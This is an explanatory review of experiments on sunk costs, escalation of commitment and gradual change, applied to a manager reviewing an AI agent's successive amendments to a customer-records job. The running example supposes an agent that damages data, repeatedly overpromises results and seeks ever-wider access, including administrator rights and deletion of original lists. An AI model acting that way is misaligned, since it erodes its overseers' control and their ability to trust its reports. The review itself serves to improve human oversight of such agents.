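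The students also became angrier and less confident as the project went on. Those who were more confident after one decision were somewhat more likely to continue at the next, but anger did not predict what they did. A reviewer who is losing confidence may therefore already be more willing to stop. Jackson and colleagues suggest that organisations should let people abandon a failing project without penalty.

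This experiment measures how long people persist, but not how much of their persistence comes from earlier approvals, because it had no comparison group of newcomers who received the same file at the fourth or fifth decision. Newcomers might also have given the minimum to a project that seemed close to completion. The money was imaginary too, which may have made continuing easier.

An earlier poker experiment in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* did include such a comparison. Fifty-one people played 100 rounds in which each new card cost twice as much as the last. In half of the rounds, the computer made one to four investments at random before the player took over. A player who had made several investments could therefore be compared with one who had inherited the same number. The table shows the fitted model's predictions for hands with a 90% chance of losing.

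| Earlier investments | Continued after inheriting them | Continued after making them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 75% | 11 points |
| 4 | 41% | 60% | 18 points |

(The differences were calculated from the unrounded percentages.) After four investments, a player with such a hand could keep 160 points by quitting, while continuing was worth 62 on average. Players in both groups quit more often as the costs rose, but those who had made the investments themselves were slower to do so, and the commitment effect grew over the series.

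This growth may not be entirely due to commitment. Players reached the later stages of their own rounds only with hands they had repeatedly decided to keep, while the random investments were not selected this way. The players' preferences could therefore explain part of the widening gap, and the later experiment that measured preferences included only one further decision per round. The pattern also depends on the chance of losing. When that chance was 50%, the gap again grew in percentage points, from about 4 to 10, but the odds ratio fell from about 3.2 to 2.2.

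The poker results show why a company could not conclude that its managers were becoming more independent just because they rejected more of an agent's later amendments. Fresh reviewers might have rejected even more of those amendments.

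## Continuing because resources are already spent: sunk-cost experiments

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later choice can recover. People show a sunk-cost effect if they are more likely to continue a course of action when more has already been spent on it, even though the future costs and benefits are the same. Sunk-cost experiments compare large past spending with little or none, and the course need not have gone badly. Most escalation experiments instead compare people who chose a course with people who inherited it.

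*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) distinguishes two types of decision. In a utilisation decision, people have paid in full for something, such as a theatre ticket, and decide whether to use it. In a progress decision, they must spend more before they get anything, as with a half-built aircraft. The manager with the customer records faces progress decisions, because each amendment requires more resources before the company has a clean database.

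### Theatre tickets and a beaten aircraft

Arkes and Blumer studied the first 60 people who came to buy 1982–83 season tickets for the Ohio University Theater. After each person had asked for a ticket, the seller charged $15, $13 or $8 at random. The normal price was $15, and the seller explained the lower prices as a promotion. Everyone had decided to buy before hearing of a discount, so the groups should have been equally keen on theatre. Arkes and Blumer left out six people who had bought as couples, since couples decide together. They collected colour-coded ticket stubs at all ten plays.

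| Price paid | People | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

During the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets than people in either discount group. This is weaker evidence than the study's fame suggests. Price had no significant effect over the whole season, and the first-half differences were significant only in one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the $15 and $13 groups is about −0.1 to 1.7 tickets. The $7 discount also had no more effect than the $2 discount, although it reduced the sunk cost much more.

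The aircraft experiment found a far larger difference. Students imagined being the president of an airline company that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, another firm began selling a radar-proof plane that was faster and far more economical. The students decided whether to spend the last 10% of the research funds on finishing their own plane. Other students imagined that the company had spent nothing, and that an employee had suggested developing such a plane after the rival's went on sale.

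| Version | Already spent | Still to pay | Chose to build the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 90% complete | $10 million | About $1 million | 41 of 48 (85%) |
| New proposal | Nothing | $1 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| New proposal, higher cost | Nothing | $10 million | 10 of 60 (17%) |

Arkes and Blumer added the third version because students might have expected a $1 million plane to be a poor one. Raising the budget did not change the answers. They also asked other students to estimate the plane's chance of financial success. Those given the nearly complete project estimated 41% on average, and those given the new proposal estimated 34%. People may continue partly because past spending makes them more optimistic, or they may become optimistic to justify continuing.

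Some of the other scenarios in the paper may have a simpler explanation. In one, students imagined they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for a trip to Wisconsin on the same weekend. They expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, but 33 of 61 (54%) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer told a different group that they had won a free trip and could pick either destination. Of these students, 44 of 86 (51%) chose Michigan, though they had paid for neither trip. Perhaps people assume that a more expensive trip is better. The original result also varied when Arkes and Blumer gave the same question to 181 more students. Only 34% chose Michigan, and those who had studied economics chose it about as often as those who had not.

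### Money spent or work nearly finished

A project that has used up most of its budget is usually also close to completion. In the aircraft experiment, the students who had spent $10 million could get a finished plane for about $1 million more. Those who had spent nothing had to develop the whole plane, for $1 million in one version and $10 million in the other. Neither version let them get the $10 million plane for its last $1 million, for example by taking over another company's nearly finished project, so the 69-point difference could come from the money already spent, the small amount of work left, or both.

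Finishing the plane was not clearly a mistake either. At a 41% chance of success, spending $1 million makes sense if a successful plane would earn more than about $2.4 million. The scenario included no earnings figure, though the rival's advantages suggest earnings would be low.

To separate the effect of money already spent from the effect of how complete a project is, a researcher has to vary them independently. For example, participants might read about a project that is either 90% or 30% complete and has cost either $9 million or $3 million, with a different group reading each combination. *Too Close to Quit* (Garland and Conlon, 1998) reports studies of this question with experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and advanced MBA students. How complete the project was strongly affected their willingness to invest, and there was no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect.

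Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, found that the commitment of 340 participants depended on both the money already spent and how complete the project was. The effect of spending was not linear, and it varied with the level of completion. Together, these results suggest that completion accounts for much of what earlier researchers had attributed to sunk costs, but they conflict on whether sunk costs have a separate effect.

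Experiments on waiting can more easily hold constant what people still have to spend. In *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (2022), Redish, Abram and colleagues analysed tasks in which people have limited time to watch short videos. Each video comes with a wait of 1 to 30 seconds, and people who accept the wait can still quit during the countdown. Someone who has waited 5 seconds of 15 and someone who has waited 15 seconds of 25 both have 10 seconds to go. People were more likely to stay when they had already waited longer, as were mice and rats waiting for food. The effect appeared mainly when the remaining wait was longer than people would normally accept for that type of video.

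Selection might explain this result. A person who accepts a 25-second wait probably wants the video more than one who accepts a 15-second wait, and so would be more likely to stay regardless of the time already spent. Other researchers built a model to show that this difference could produce an apparent sunk-cost effect. Redish and colleagues replied that the effect remained in the model even when the simulated participants accepted every offer. The effect therefore doesn't require selection, but the model doesn't show how much selection contributed to the behaviour of real people.

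Favouring a nearly finished project is often sensible because finishing it requires few further resources. It becomes an error when people value finishing for its own sake. The manager's fifth amendment, to delete the three original lists, could look like a small last step in a nearly finished job. The deletion would take the agent seconds, but it is riskier than any earlier step.

### How the findings have replicated

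The best-replicated sunk-cost finding is that people say they are more likely to use a ticket they paid for than one they got free. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples. For this one, participants imagined having either a paid or a free ticket to see their favourite football team on a freezing day, and rated how likely they were to go. The earlier study had found only a marginal difference between the two versions, but the effect was one of the ten that replicated consistently. Closeness to completion cannot explain it, because the same things remain to be done in both versions.

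Roth and colleagues combined about 100 comparisons from studies published between 1976 and 2013. The average effect was d = 0.50. It was 0.58 for utilisation decisions and 0.44 for progress decisions, but the difference was not significant. The results varied far more than chance would produce. The figure for progress decisions includes any effect of completion, because many of the original studies did not separate it from the effect of spending. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take about 150 unpublished null results to reduce the average to 0.2, but this calculation does not correct the average for publication bias.

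The sunk-cost effect on utilisation decisions faded with time after the payment, as it seemed to in the second half of the theatre season. The effect on progress decisions was larger after a long delay. Training in economics made no significant difference to either type of decision.

The evidence on time is less settled. In 2001 Dilip Soman reported that people give less attention to time they have already spent than to money they have already spent. In *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (2023), Petrov, Chan and colleagues repeated three of Soman's studies in a registered report with 821 Americans recruited online. They measured the effects on a scale from 0 to 1 that can be read much like a correlation.

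| Comparison | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, difference between money and time | .61 | .38 |
| Study 2, sunk-cost effect for money | .32 | .23 |
| Study 2, sunk-cost effect for time | .02 | .32 |

The first study replicated with a smaller effect. The second did not, because time already spent swayed people about as much as money did. The replication also found no support for Soman's claim that encouraging people to account for time as they do for money increases the effect.

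Chambers (2023), in *Mixed evidence for the hypothesis that sunk cost effects are weaker for time than money*, published the reviews of the replication with his decision. One reviewer, Christopher Olivola, warned that experienced online participants have probably seen sunk-cost scenarios before and learned what they were about. That might have weakened the effects for money, but it is a poor explanation for a much stronger effect of time. Soman, the other reviewer, was satisfied with the study and commented that time seems more malleable than most other resources.

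The evidence for a sunk-cost effect from effort is weaker. In *Sunk-Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* (2009), Cunha and Caldieraro reported that people who had put more mental work into choosing a product were more likely to stay with it after learning of a slightly better one. Ross Otto tried three times to reproduce the result and failed each time. FORRT's entry of the same title lists no successful replication.

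The idea that people dislike waste has better support. In another of Arkes and Blumer's scenarios, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students (77%) chose to buy the press. When the owner had spent the same sum on a different new press, only 43 of 81 (53%) did, although the competitor's press offered the same percentage improvement. Here past spending made people turn down a bargain, apparently because accepting it would have made the earlier purchase look wasteful.

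In *Revisiting the psychology of waste* (2025), a registered report, Zhu and Feldman tested whether an aversion to waste affects people's choices, using three scenarios that Arkes published in 1996. Two replicated, and in one of them participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice. The third did not replicate, but the difference between its two versions had not affected participants as intended, so the result is weak evidence about whether an aversion to waste matters.

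### Real money and real effort

Most of these participants only imagined spending anything, and experiments with real costs have had less consistent results. Roth and colleagues describe a large field experiment by Ashraf and colleagues, who sold a water purification solution to households in Zambia at different prices. Households that had paid more did not use more of it. In a computer treasure hunt designed by Friedman and colleagues, players paid to sail to an island and then decided how long to keep digging. Most ignored what the voyage had cost. But Robbert found that the price people had paid for cards affected how they gambled in a card game. Baliga and Ely found the reverse of the usual effect, except when people had to rely on memory.

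People may also keep something because they own it, regardless of the money or effort they spent to get it. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) controlled for this by having some participants work for a lottery and giving it to others for free. When offered a better lottery in exchange, 23% of those who had worked for theirs kept it, compared with 7% of those who had received it for free.

Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, suggest that earlier studies of effort failed because they used utilisation decisions, where people get something whichever option they choose. In a progress decision, someone who stops gets nothing for the effort. The researchers therefore offered participants "projects" with a stated chance of earning a dollar. To pursue a project, participants had to solve a mental arithmetic problem. Some projects then turned out to need a second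 problem, with a new difficulty and chance of success, and participants could continue or give up. The researchers compared these decisions with first decisions on projects that needed only one problem.

The experiment had 36 participants in the laboratory, and a repeat had 89 online. The table shows the fitted model's estimates for the online participants when the chance of success was 50%.

| Problem already solved | Willing to solve an easier problem | Willing to solve a harder problem |
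|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 48% |
| Easier | 96% | 86% |
| Harder | 93% | 93% |

People were much more willing to work on a project once they had solved one problem for it. The completion confound may account for part of the increase, because people making a first decision knew that a second problem might follow, while people making a second decision had only one problem left. Selection may account for more of it, since people reached a second decision only if they had been willing to start.

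Comparing people who had solved an easier problem with people who had solved a harder one keeps the remaining work equal. When the next problem was harder, people who had already solved a harder one were about 7 points more likely to continue. When it was easier, they were about 3 points less likely to. A sunk-cost effect should have made people more willing to continue in both cases, although there was little room for an increase when nearly everyone continued anyway. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that people may have felt more confident about a difficult problem just after solving another. Their results are good evidence that people who have started a demanding task tend to continue it, but weaker evidence that they do so because of the amount of effort already spent.

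### Counting only what lies ahead

The decision to continue or stop should depend only on costs and benefits that can still change. Suppose the company has spent $9,000, mostly in staff time, on reorganising its customer records and needs another $4,000 to finish. A clean database would be worth $10,000, but the agent has damaged some addresses, and the manager now puts the chance of success at 30%. If the work stops today, the merged copy is still worth $500.

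- Continuing is worth 30% of $10,000, minus $4,000, which is −$1,000.
- Stopping is worth $500.

The manager should stop, because stopping is better by $1,500. Subtracting the $9,000 already spent from both options gives −$10,000 for continuing and −$8,500 for stopping, so stopping is still better by $1,500. The answer would be the same if the company had already spent $900 or $90,000.

The past can still matter through its effect on the future. Each row below changes one fact in the example.

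| Change | Value of continuing | Value of stopping | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1,000 | $500 | Stop |
| Tests on the finished part raise the chance of success to 60% | $2,000 | $500 | Continue |
| Stopping would mean paying $3,000 to restore the live database | −$1,000 | −$2,500 | Continue |
| Breaking a promise to a client would cost $2,000 in lost business | −$1,000 | −$1,500 | Continue |

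The second row illustrates information, the third switching costs, and the fourth reputation. None of the calculations includes the $9,000. The reputation in the fourth row is the company's. A manager who fears looking foolish has a real reason to continue, but the company does not share that reason and would lose $1,500 if the manager acted on it.

It can also be reasonable to keep waiting for a bus. Arkes and Blumer accept Northcraft and Wolf's argument that a long wait makes it more likely that the bus will arrive soon. But if the wait has been so long that the bus has probably broken down, the passenger has a reason to leave.

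Even a manager who ignores sunk costs can spend too much. If the agent promises at every stage that another $4,000 will certainly produce a database worth $10,000, each request looks worth approving on its own. After three broken promises, the company has spent $12,000 and still has no database. The money is gone, but the broken promises are evidence that the next estimate is also too low. A reviewer who disregards the whole history to avoid the sunk-cost effect would miss that evidence.

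### Work that someone else has done

In eight experiments with 6,076 people, Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, found that someone else's spending can influence whether people persist, which suggests that they do not persist only to justify their own spending. *How Other People’s Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes several of the scenarios. In one, people choosing between two trips were more likely to take the one they liked less if its ticket had cost more, whether they had bought the ticket themselves or friends had bought it for them. In another, people decided whether to keep eating an expensive cake from a distant bakery. According to the Association for Psychological Science, it made no obvious difference whether the buyer was a friend, a work acquaintance or a stranger.

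Arkes and Blumer had found something similar in 1985, when they rewrote the aircraft scenario to be about another company. Of the students who read that the project was 90% complete, 37 of 58 (64%) thought the company should finish it, compared with 2 of 37 (5%) when it had spent nothing. In both conditions, students were less willing to spend than when they imagined being the president, but the odds ratio for the effect of past spending was similar (about 31, compared with about 29). As in the original, the project with past spending was also nearly complete, so the comparison can't separate the effects of spending and completion.

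Later studies suggest that other people's effort matters because people feel they owe something to whoever made it. De Mattei and Michael ran four preregistered experiments with 1,481 people. In some of the experiments, stopping would waste nothing because the resource could serve another goal. Someone else's effort still made participants more likely to persist, in one experiment more than their own effort did. Another experiment suggested that participants were responding to what they thought others expected of them.

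*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports the same pattern in a task with real effort. Participants persisted more after a partner had worked on the task, and also when they believed the partner could see their decision. The researchers had not predicted the second result, so it needs replication.

These findings matter for a company that brings in a fresh reviewer. Suppose the manager and the new reviewer both read that the agent has completed two days of work, and both approve the fifth amendment to avoid wasting that work. The commitment effect is then zero, but both approvals may still be wrong.

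None of these experiments involved work by an AI agent. If people persist because they feel they owe it to whoever did the work, the effect should be weaker for an agent, since most people would not expect it to feel let down. The reviewer might still feel they owe it to the colleagues who set the agent up. If people persist mainly because they dislike waste, it should matter less who did the work, though two days of an agent's time may cost so little that not much would be wasted.

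A company could reduce the risk by showing reviewers test results and the resources needed to finish or undo the work, instead of the number of hours worked or steps completed. Reviewers need this information to compare the future results of continuing and stopping. Hours and steps are poor guides to whether the next step is worthwhile, and showing them encourages reviewers to protect what the agent has already done.

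## Accepting another person's work as it changes gradually

A reviewer who doesn't care how much work has gone into the plan might still approve a bad fifth amendment because it differs so little from the fourth. Similarly, an auditor who would probably object to illegal accounts after three years of sound ones may accept the same accounts if the company has bent the rules a little further each year.

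In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) used this example to introduce four experiments on gradual change in other people's work. These experiments resemble a review of amendments more closely than those on favours, shocks or investments do. But the results are much less trustworthy than they once seemed, and Bazerman no longer stands by them.

### Inflated estimates of a jar of pennies

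In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies. They began by estimating the contents themselves, then acted as approvers, accepting or rejecting the estimate that came with each new photograph. To accept an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount.

The jar always held about $10. Half of the approvers saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups then saw identical estimates of about $14 until round 16. Nobody received feedback until the end.

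Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for those they rejected. The computer checked one decision in ten at random and fined approvers $5 if they had accepted an estimate outside the 10% margin. An approver who knew that a $14 estimate was false could still expect to gain slightly by accepting it, because accepting earned 56 cents and the fine averaged 50 cents.

Gino and Bazerman chose these payments to imitate an auditor's dependence on a client's fees. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that professionals are often unaware of how much such conflicts have compromised them.

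The later experiments used the same jar and the same two patterns of inflation, but some changed the payments. The table shows how often approvers accepted the $14 estimates.

| Experiment | Payment | People | Gradual inflation | Sudden inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For accepting, with a possible fine | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | For accepting, with a possible fine | 74 | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | For accepting, with a possible fine | 73 | 56% | 32% |
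| 3 | Fixed fee | 75 | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | $1 for each correct decision | 65 | 19% | 3% |

In the first experiment, approval rates in the two groups differed by 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 13 to 42). The fourth experiment removed any financial reason to accept a false estimate. Approval fell sharply in both groups, but a difference of about 16 points remained (interval about 4 to 29). Money therefore explains much of the approval in the other experiments, but not the whole difference between gradual and sudden inflation.

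The second experiment tested whether gradual inflation changed what people believed about the jar. After 12 rounds as approvers, participants gave their own estimates and earned money if these were within 10% of the truth. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the sudden group. Gradual inflation seems to have shifted people's beliefs, but not nearly enough to justify their signatures. To accept $14 honestly, an approver would have to believe the jar held at least $12.73. If the gradual group's estimates followed a bell curve, only about one person in nine believed that, yet 59% had accepted a $14 estimate in round 12.

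In the third experiment, Gino and Bazerman looked for signs that people were unaware of what they were accepting. Approvers in the gradual group decided faster (5.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.4). Afterwards, all participants completed 12 word fragments, such as one that could become "cheat" or "chime". The gradual group produced fewer words related to dishonesty (0.96 on average, compared with 1.34).

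Gino and Bazerman interpreted both results as evidence that gradual inflation partly escapes conscious attention. But a sudden jump from $10 to $14 would surprise people, slow them down and make them think of cheating, so the differences may come from the sudden group's reaction to the jump. People who decided quickly may also have noticed the inflation and not cared. Gino and Bazerman acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiments whether people failed to notice the change or noticed it but did not see it as unethical.

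### How closely the task resembles a review of amendments

Like the manager with the customer records, the approvers repeatedly judged someone else's work and signed their decisions. They benefited from accepting the work and were checked only occasionally. Both groups judged the same estimates from round 11 on, so any difference had to come from what they had seen and done before.

However, the experiment compared gradual change with sudden change, not committed reviewers with fresh ones. The sudden group had also made ten earlier decisions, all on accurate estimates, which had taught them what $10 in pennies looks like. Fresh reviewers might have accepted $14 more often than the sudden group did. If 40% of them would have accepted it, only 12 points of the 28-point difference in the first experiment would separate the gradual group from fresh reviewers. The other 16 would come from the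 sudden group's practice.

Some of the gradual group's leniency may also have been reasonable. As far as they knew, the estimates could have come from other participants who had seen the same photographs, so a run of high estimates was some evidence that the jar held more than it seemed to, though weak evidence because they knew estimators earned more for higher estimates.

An approved amendment also changes the plan that the next one builds on, whereas accepting an estimate in round 10 had no effect on the jar in round 11. The manager therefore has more reason than the approvers had to treat the last decision as settled.

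### What is on record about the paper

In the Many Co-Authors project, Francesca Gino's collaborators report where the data in their joint papers came from. According to the project's entry for *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, while Max Bazerman never had the raw data and lacks what is needed to reproduce the published results. In a statement dated February 25, 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he had lost faith in the paper's claims.

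FORRT's *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, a list of replications of work from that journal, records one replication of the paper, and it failed. It may well be the same replication Bazerman joined, so the two records should not count as two failures.

Harvard Business School investigated four of Gino's other papers and found research misconduct, and Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing, as Bazerman's *Inside an Academic Scandal* (2025) acknowledges. The 2009 paper was not one of the four, and the findings do not show that anyone fabricated its data. They do make it more important to check those data, which nobody can do if they are lost.

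The paper also contains a statistical error. In the second experiment, 74 people each made two decisions about a $14 estimate, for a total of 148, but the published test uses 200. Treating 43% and 12% as counts out of 100 gives exactly the published result, so this looks like an ordinary mistake. The difference would still be significant with the correct total.

Failed replications are common even for papers with no such history. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, and only about half replicated. Suppose we had given the jar experiments a 50% chance of being right, and the replication had a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. A failure would then lower the 50% to about 10%. An effect smaller than the original could still exist, because a replication is more likely to miss it.

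The jar experiments have a useful design, but their result is unreliable because it failed to replicate. We should not use the 28-point difference to predict how often managers will approve a dangerous amendment, or treat the paper as evidence that gradual change gets past reviewers at all. The failed replication does not show that reviewers are good at noticing gradual change either.

### Small transgressions of one's own

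Welsh, Ordóñez, Snyder and Christian (2015) ran four multi-round studies of whether people's own misconduct grows gradually. They reported that a series of gradually increasing indiscretions led people to behave less ethically, and they attributed this to moral disengagement, in which people find excuses for what they do. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope* quotes Ordóñez's examples of such excuses, including "No one got hurt" and "Everyone does it". Someone who has excused a small lapse this way finds a slightly larger one easier to excuse.

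The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one experiment in which researchers prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just before they had a chance to cheat. This suggests that the effect is not automatic.

*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025), a later paper on repeated opportunities to be dishonest, cites the 2015 studies as suggesting that people disengage more readily when changes are gradual than when they are abrupt. People also tend to cheat more when they know an opportunity is the last one, so a rise in cheating over several rounds is not enough to show that small transgressions caused larger ones. Studies of this kind therefore need a comparison group that faces the final temptation without the earlier steps.

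Misconduct can depend on the tone that managers set as well as on gradual steps. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (2020) studied both and found that executives were willing to misreport earnings when the chief financial officer set a positive tone, such as a kind attitude toward employees.

The broadest evidence on whether one bad act leads to another comes from *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024). It reports two meta-analyses of experiments in which people performed, recalled or imagined a good or bad act and then had a chance to do another. One combined 217 effects of good first acts, and the other 132 effects of bad ones. The table shows the average difference from a neutral control group.

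| First act | Behaviour measured afterwards | Effects | Average size (g) | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to a small request for help | Agreeing to a larger one | 37 | 0.44 | Helped more |
| Other good acts | Good | 109 | 0.03 | No reliable change |
| Good act | Bad | 67 | 0.25 | Behaved worse |
| Bad act | Good | 113 | 0.27 | Behaved better |
| Bad act | Bad | 18 | 0.02 | No reliable change |

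Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable tendency for people to behave worse after a bad act under any condition they examined, as would be expected if small wrongs generally led to larger ones. On average, people behaved slightly better after a bad act, as if making up for it. Unpublished null results may have inflated that average effect, which could be zero after correction. The average also includes door-in-the-face experiments, because the researchers counted refusing to help as a bad act.

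The evidence against a slippery slope is limited, because only 18 of the 132 effects came from studies that measured bad behaviour after a bad act. The interval for the average of those 18 extends more than a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction, so a modest tendency toward further misconduct is still possible. Most of the experiments also used a single first act, whereas Welsh and colleagues studied a series that grew gradually. The result Welsh and colleagues found could hold for such a series even if a single bad act doesn't lead to more.

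Only the foot-in-the-door experiments with requests for help found reliable consistency. Their effect size, g = 0.44, corresponds to a correlation of about .21. This is somewhat higher than the .09 to .17 in the older meta-analyses, which also covered requests with no moral content. Ferguson and colleagues knew of no high-powered replication of these experiments and recommended treating 0.44 as an upper estimate.

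Self-perception theory does not explain the pattern well. It predicts more consistency when the first act takes real effort and when the two acts are of the same kind, but neither factor made a detectable difference once Ferguson and colleagues accounted for the other features of the studies. They suggest that the growing size of the requests might set foot-in-the-door experiments apart, though they could not test this. The manager also receives growing requests, but for permission rather than help.

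None of these results shows whether reviewers overlook gradual change. The participants in the two meta-analyses made choices about their own conduct, such as whether to cheat or give to charity. An approver who accepts an inflated estimate may not have knowingly done anything wrong in earlier rounds, and so would have nothing to excuse or make up for. A person could behave scrupulously and still miss a slow change in someone else's work.

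### Not noticing, comparing with the last version, or avoiding a reversal

A reviewer could approve a gradual change without noticing it. Gino and Bazerman cite research by Daniel Simons showing that people often miss gradual visual changes right in front of them. Such a reviewer would think in round 11 that the estimates had barely changed since the start.

A reviewer may also notice the change but judge each version against the previous one. An estimate of $14.02 looks reasonable next to the previous round's $13.59, but the approver should compare it with the jar. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick call this the induction mechanism, in which people use past behaviour as the benchmark for judging new behaviour. The higher estimates that people gave in the second jar experiment would be evidence that their benchmark had shifted, if that result were reliable.

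A third reviewer may know that $14 is too high but be reluctant to reject it after approving $13.59. Self-justification would produce this reluctance. The equal steps in Milgram's experiments could have had the same effect.

All three problems would make an approver more lenient than a fresh reviewer, so a measured commitment effect could include any of them. But only reluctance to contradict an earlier approval depends on the reviewer having approved an earlier version. An experiment could separate the three problems by adding people who watch the earlier rounds without deciding anything, and by showing some approvers the original and current versions side by side.

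| Explanation | People who only watched | Approvers who see both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticing the change | As lenient as approvers | Become stricter |
| Comparing with the last version | As lenient as approvers | Become stricter if they judge by the original |
| Reluctance to contradict an approval | Stricter than approvers | May stay lenient |

The published jar results do not fit the third explanation well. In the first experiment, 26% of the gradual group accepted an estimate of $14.02 in round 11, and 61% accepted one of $14.01 in round 12. So at least 13 of the 38 people in that group contradicted their last decision by accepting an estimate almost identical to the one they had just rejected. Approval in the sudden group also rose, from 3% to 24%. Perhaps the photograph in round 11 made the jar look emptier. Gino and Bazerman suggest that people may have become less sensitive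 to violations as the violations were repeated.

The manager is unlikely to overlook any single amendment, because the agent has to name the permission it wants. It is easier to miss that the amendments together will leave the company without a clean copy to go back to, because this doesn't appear in any single request. The manager may also see access to the administrator's account as a minor addition to the access already granted, although it is a large change from the original plan, which let the agent work only on a copy.

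Putting the original plan next to the current one could help with both problems. It might do little for a manager who sees the danger but does not want to admit that the third amendment was a mistake. In that case, someone who did not approve that amendment would need to decide on the fifth.

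## Weighing new evidence after a first decision

A manager who wants only the right answer may still judge an amendment differently after approving earlier ones. Suppose a test report arrives after the third amendment and shows that a few of the corrected addresses in the live database are wrong. The manager has nobody to please and has lost little or no money. If they give the report less weight because they approved the amendment, commitment affects their judgement as well as their willingness to say yes.

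### Estimating an average in two halves

Bronfman, Brezis and colleagues looked for such an effect with strings of numbers in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information* (2015). Participants watched eight two-digit numbers appear for half a second each. A cue then signalled whether they should judge the average so far as above or below 50, or just press the space bar. In the rounds that continued, eight more numbers followed, and participants estimated the average of all 16.

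Everyone did both kinds of round, and the cue came only after the first eight numbers, so people could not have watched those numbers differently in either kind. In the space-bar rounds, people saw the first half of the evidence without deciding anything, like a fresh reviewer with the full file. Most experiments on favours and investments lacked this comparison.

After making a choice, people gave later numbers less weight and estimated the overall average less accurately. In a second experiment, which used visual evidence, making a choice made people less likely to revise their decisions.

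*Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence* (Talluri, Urai and colleagues, 2018) used a similar task with moving dots. People watched a cloud of dots for 750 milliseconds and said whether it was moving clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. A second cloud appeared two seconds after the first, and people then estimated the average direction of the two. Of the 16 volunteers, two did not finish and four gave estimates that barely followed the true direction, so the results come from 10 people. Each did more than 3,000 rounds, so the measurements of those 10 are precise, but such a small sample is a weak basis for judging how common the effect is.

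In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2021) compared making a choice with pressing a button without choosing, in both tasks. The second half of the evidence again counted for less after a choice, but the first half gained about as much weight as the second half lost. People relied more on the second half when they had not made a choice, and more on the first half when they had.

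People's estimates also rose with the true average at about the same rate whether or not they had chosen. That rate depends mainly on the sum of the two weights, so it can stay the same while individual estimates become less accurate. This result can therefore be consistent with the 2015 finding that choosing made estimates worse.

### Losing sensitivity or taking sides

A choice could make people less sensitive to all later evidence, or only to evidence against what they chose. The researchers separated these possibilities with a weighted sum:

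estimate = w₁ × first half + w₂ × second half + random error

Each half is measured as its distance from a reference point, such as 50 in the number task. Because the halves are equally long, both weights should be 0.5. Suppose the first eight numbers average 54, and the participant says "above 50". The table shows the resulting estimates, using invented weights and leaving out the random error.

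| Pattern | w₁ | w₂ if the second half agrees | w₂ if it disagrees | Estimate if the second half averages 60 | Estimate if it averages 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 57 | 47 |
| General loss of sensitivity | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 56.4 | 48.4 |
| Favouring evidence that agrees | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 58 | 48 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 57.4 | 49.4 |

Someone with the weights in the last row still estimates an average below 50 when the second half averages 40. But if the second half averages 44, the true average is 49 and this person estimates 50.6, so they wrongly keep their first answer.

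In the 2018 analysis, people gave more weight to evidence that agreed with their choice than to evidence that disagreed, in both the motion task and the number task. In the 2021 analysis, people with a larger general loss of sensitivity also favoured agreeing evidence more, so the two effects may have a common cause.

Talluri and colleagues also tested simpler explanations. People might misperceive both clouds in the same way, which would make the choice and the final estimate agree even if choosing had no effect. A model based on this idea fitted worse for nine of the ten people. Choosing might instead add a fixed bias towards the chosen side. The data showed some sign of such a bias, but it could not explain why people were worse at telling weak evidence from strong when the evidence went against their choice. If the same thing happens in a review, a manager who has already approved a change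 will find it harder to tell a serious warning from a minor one.

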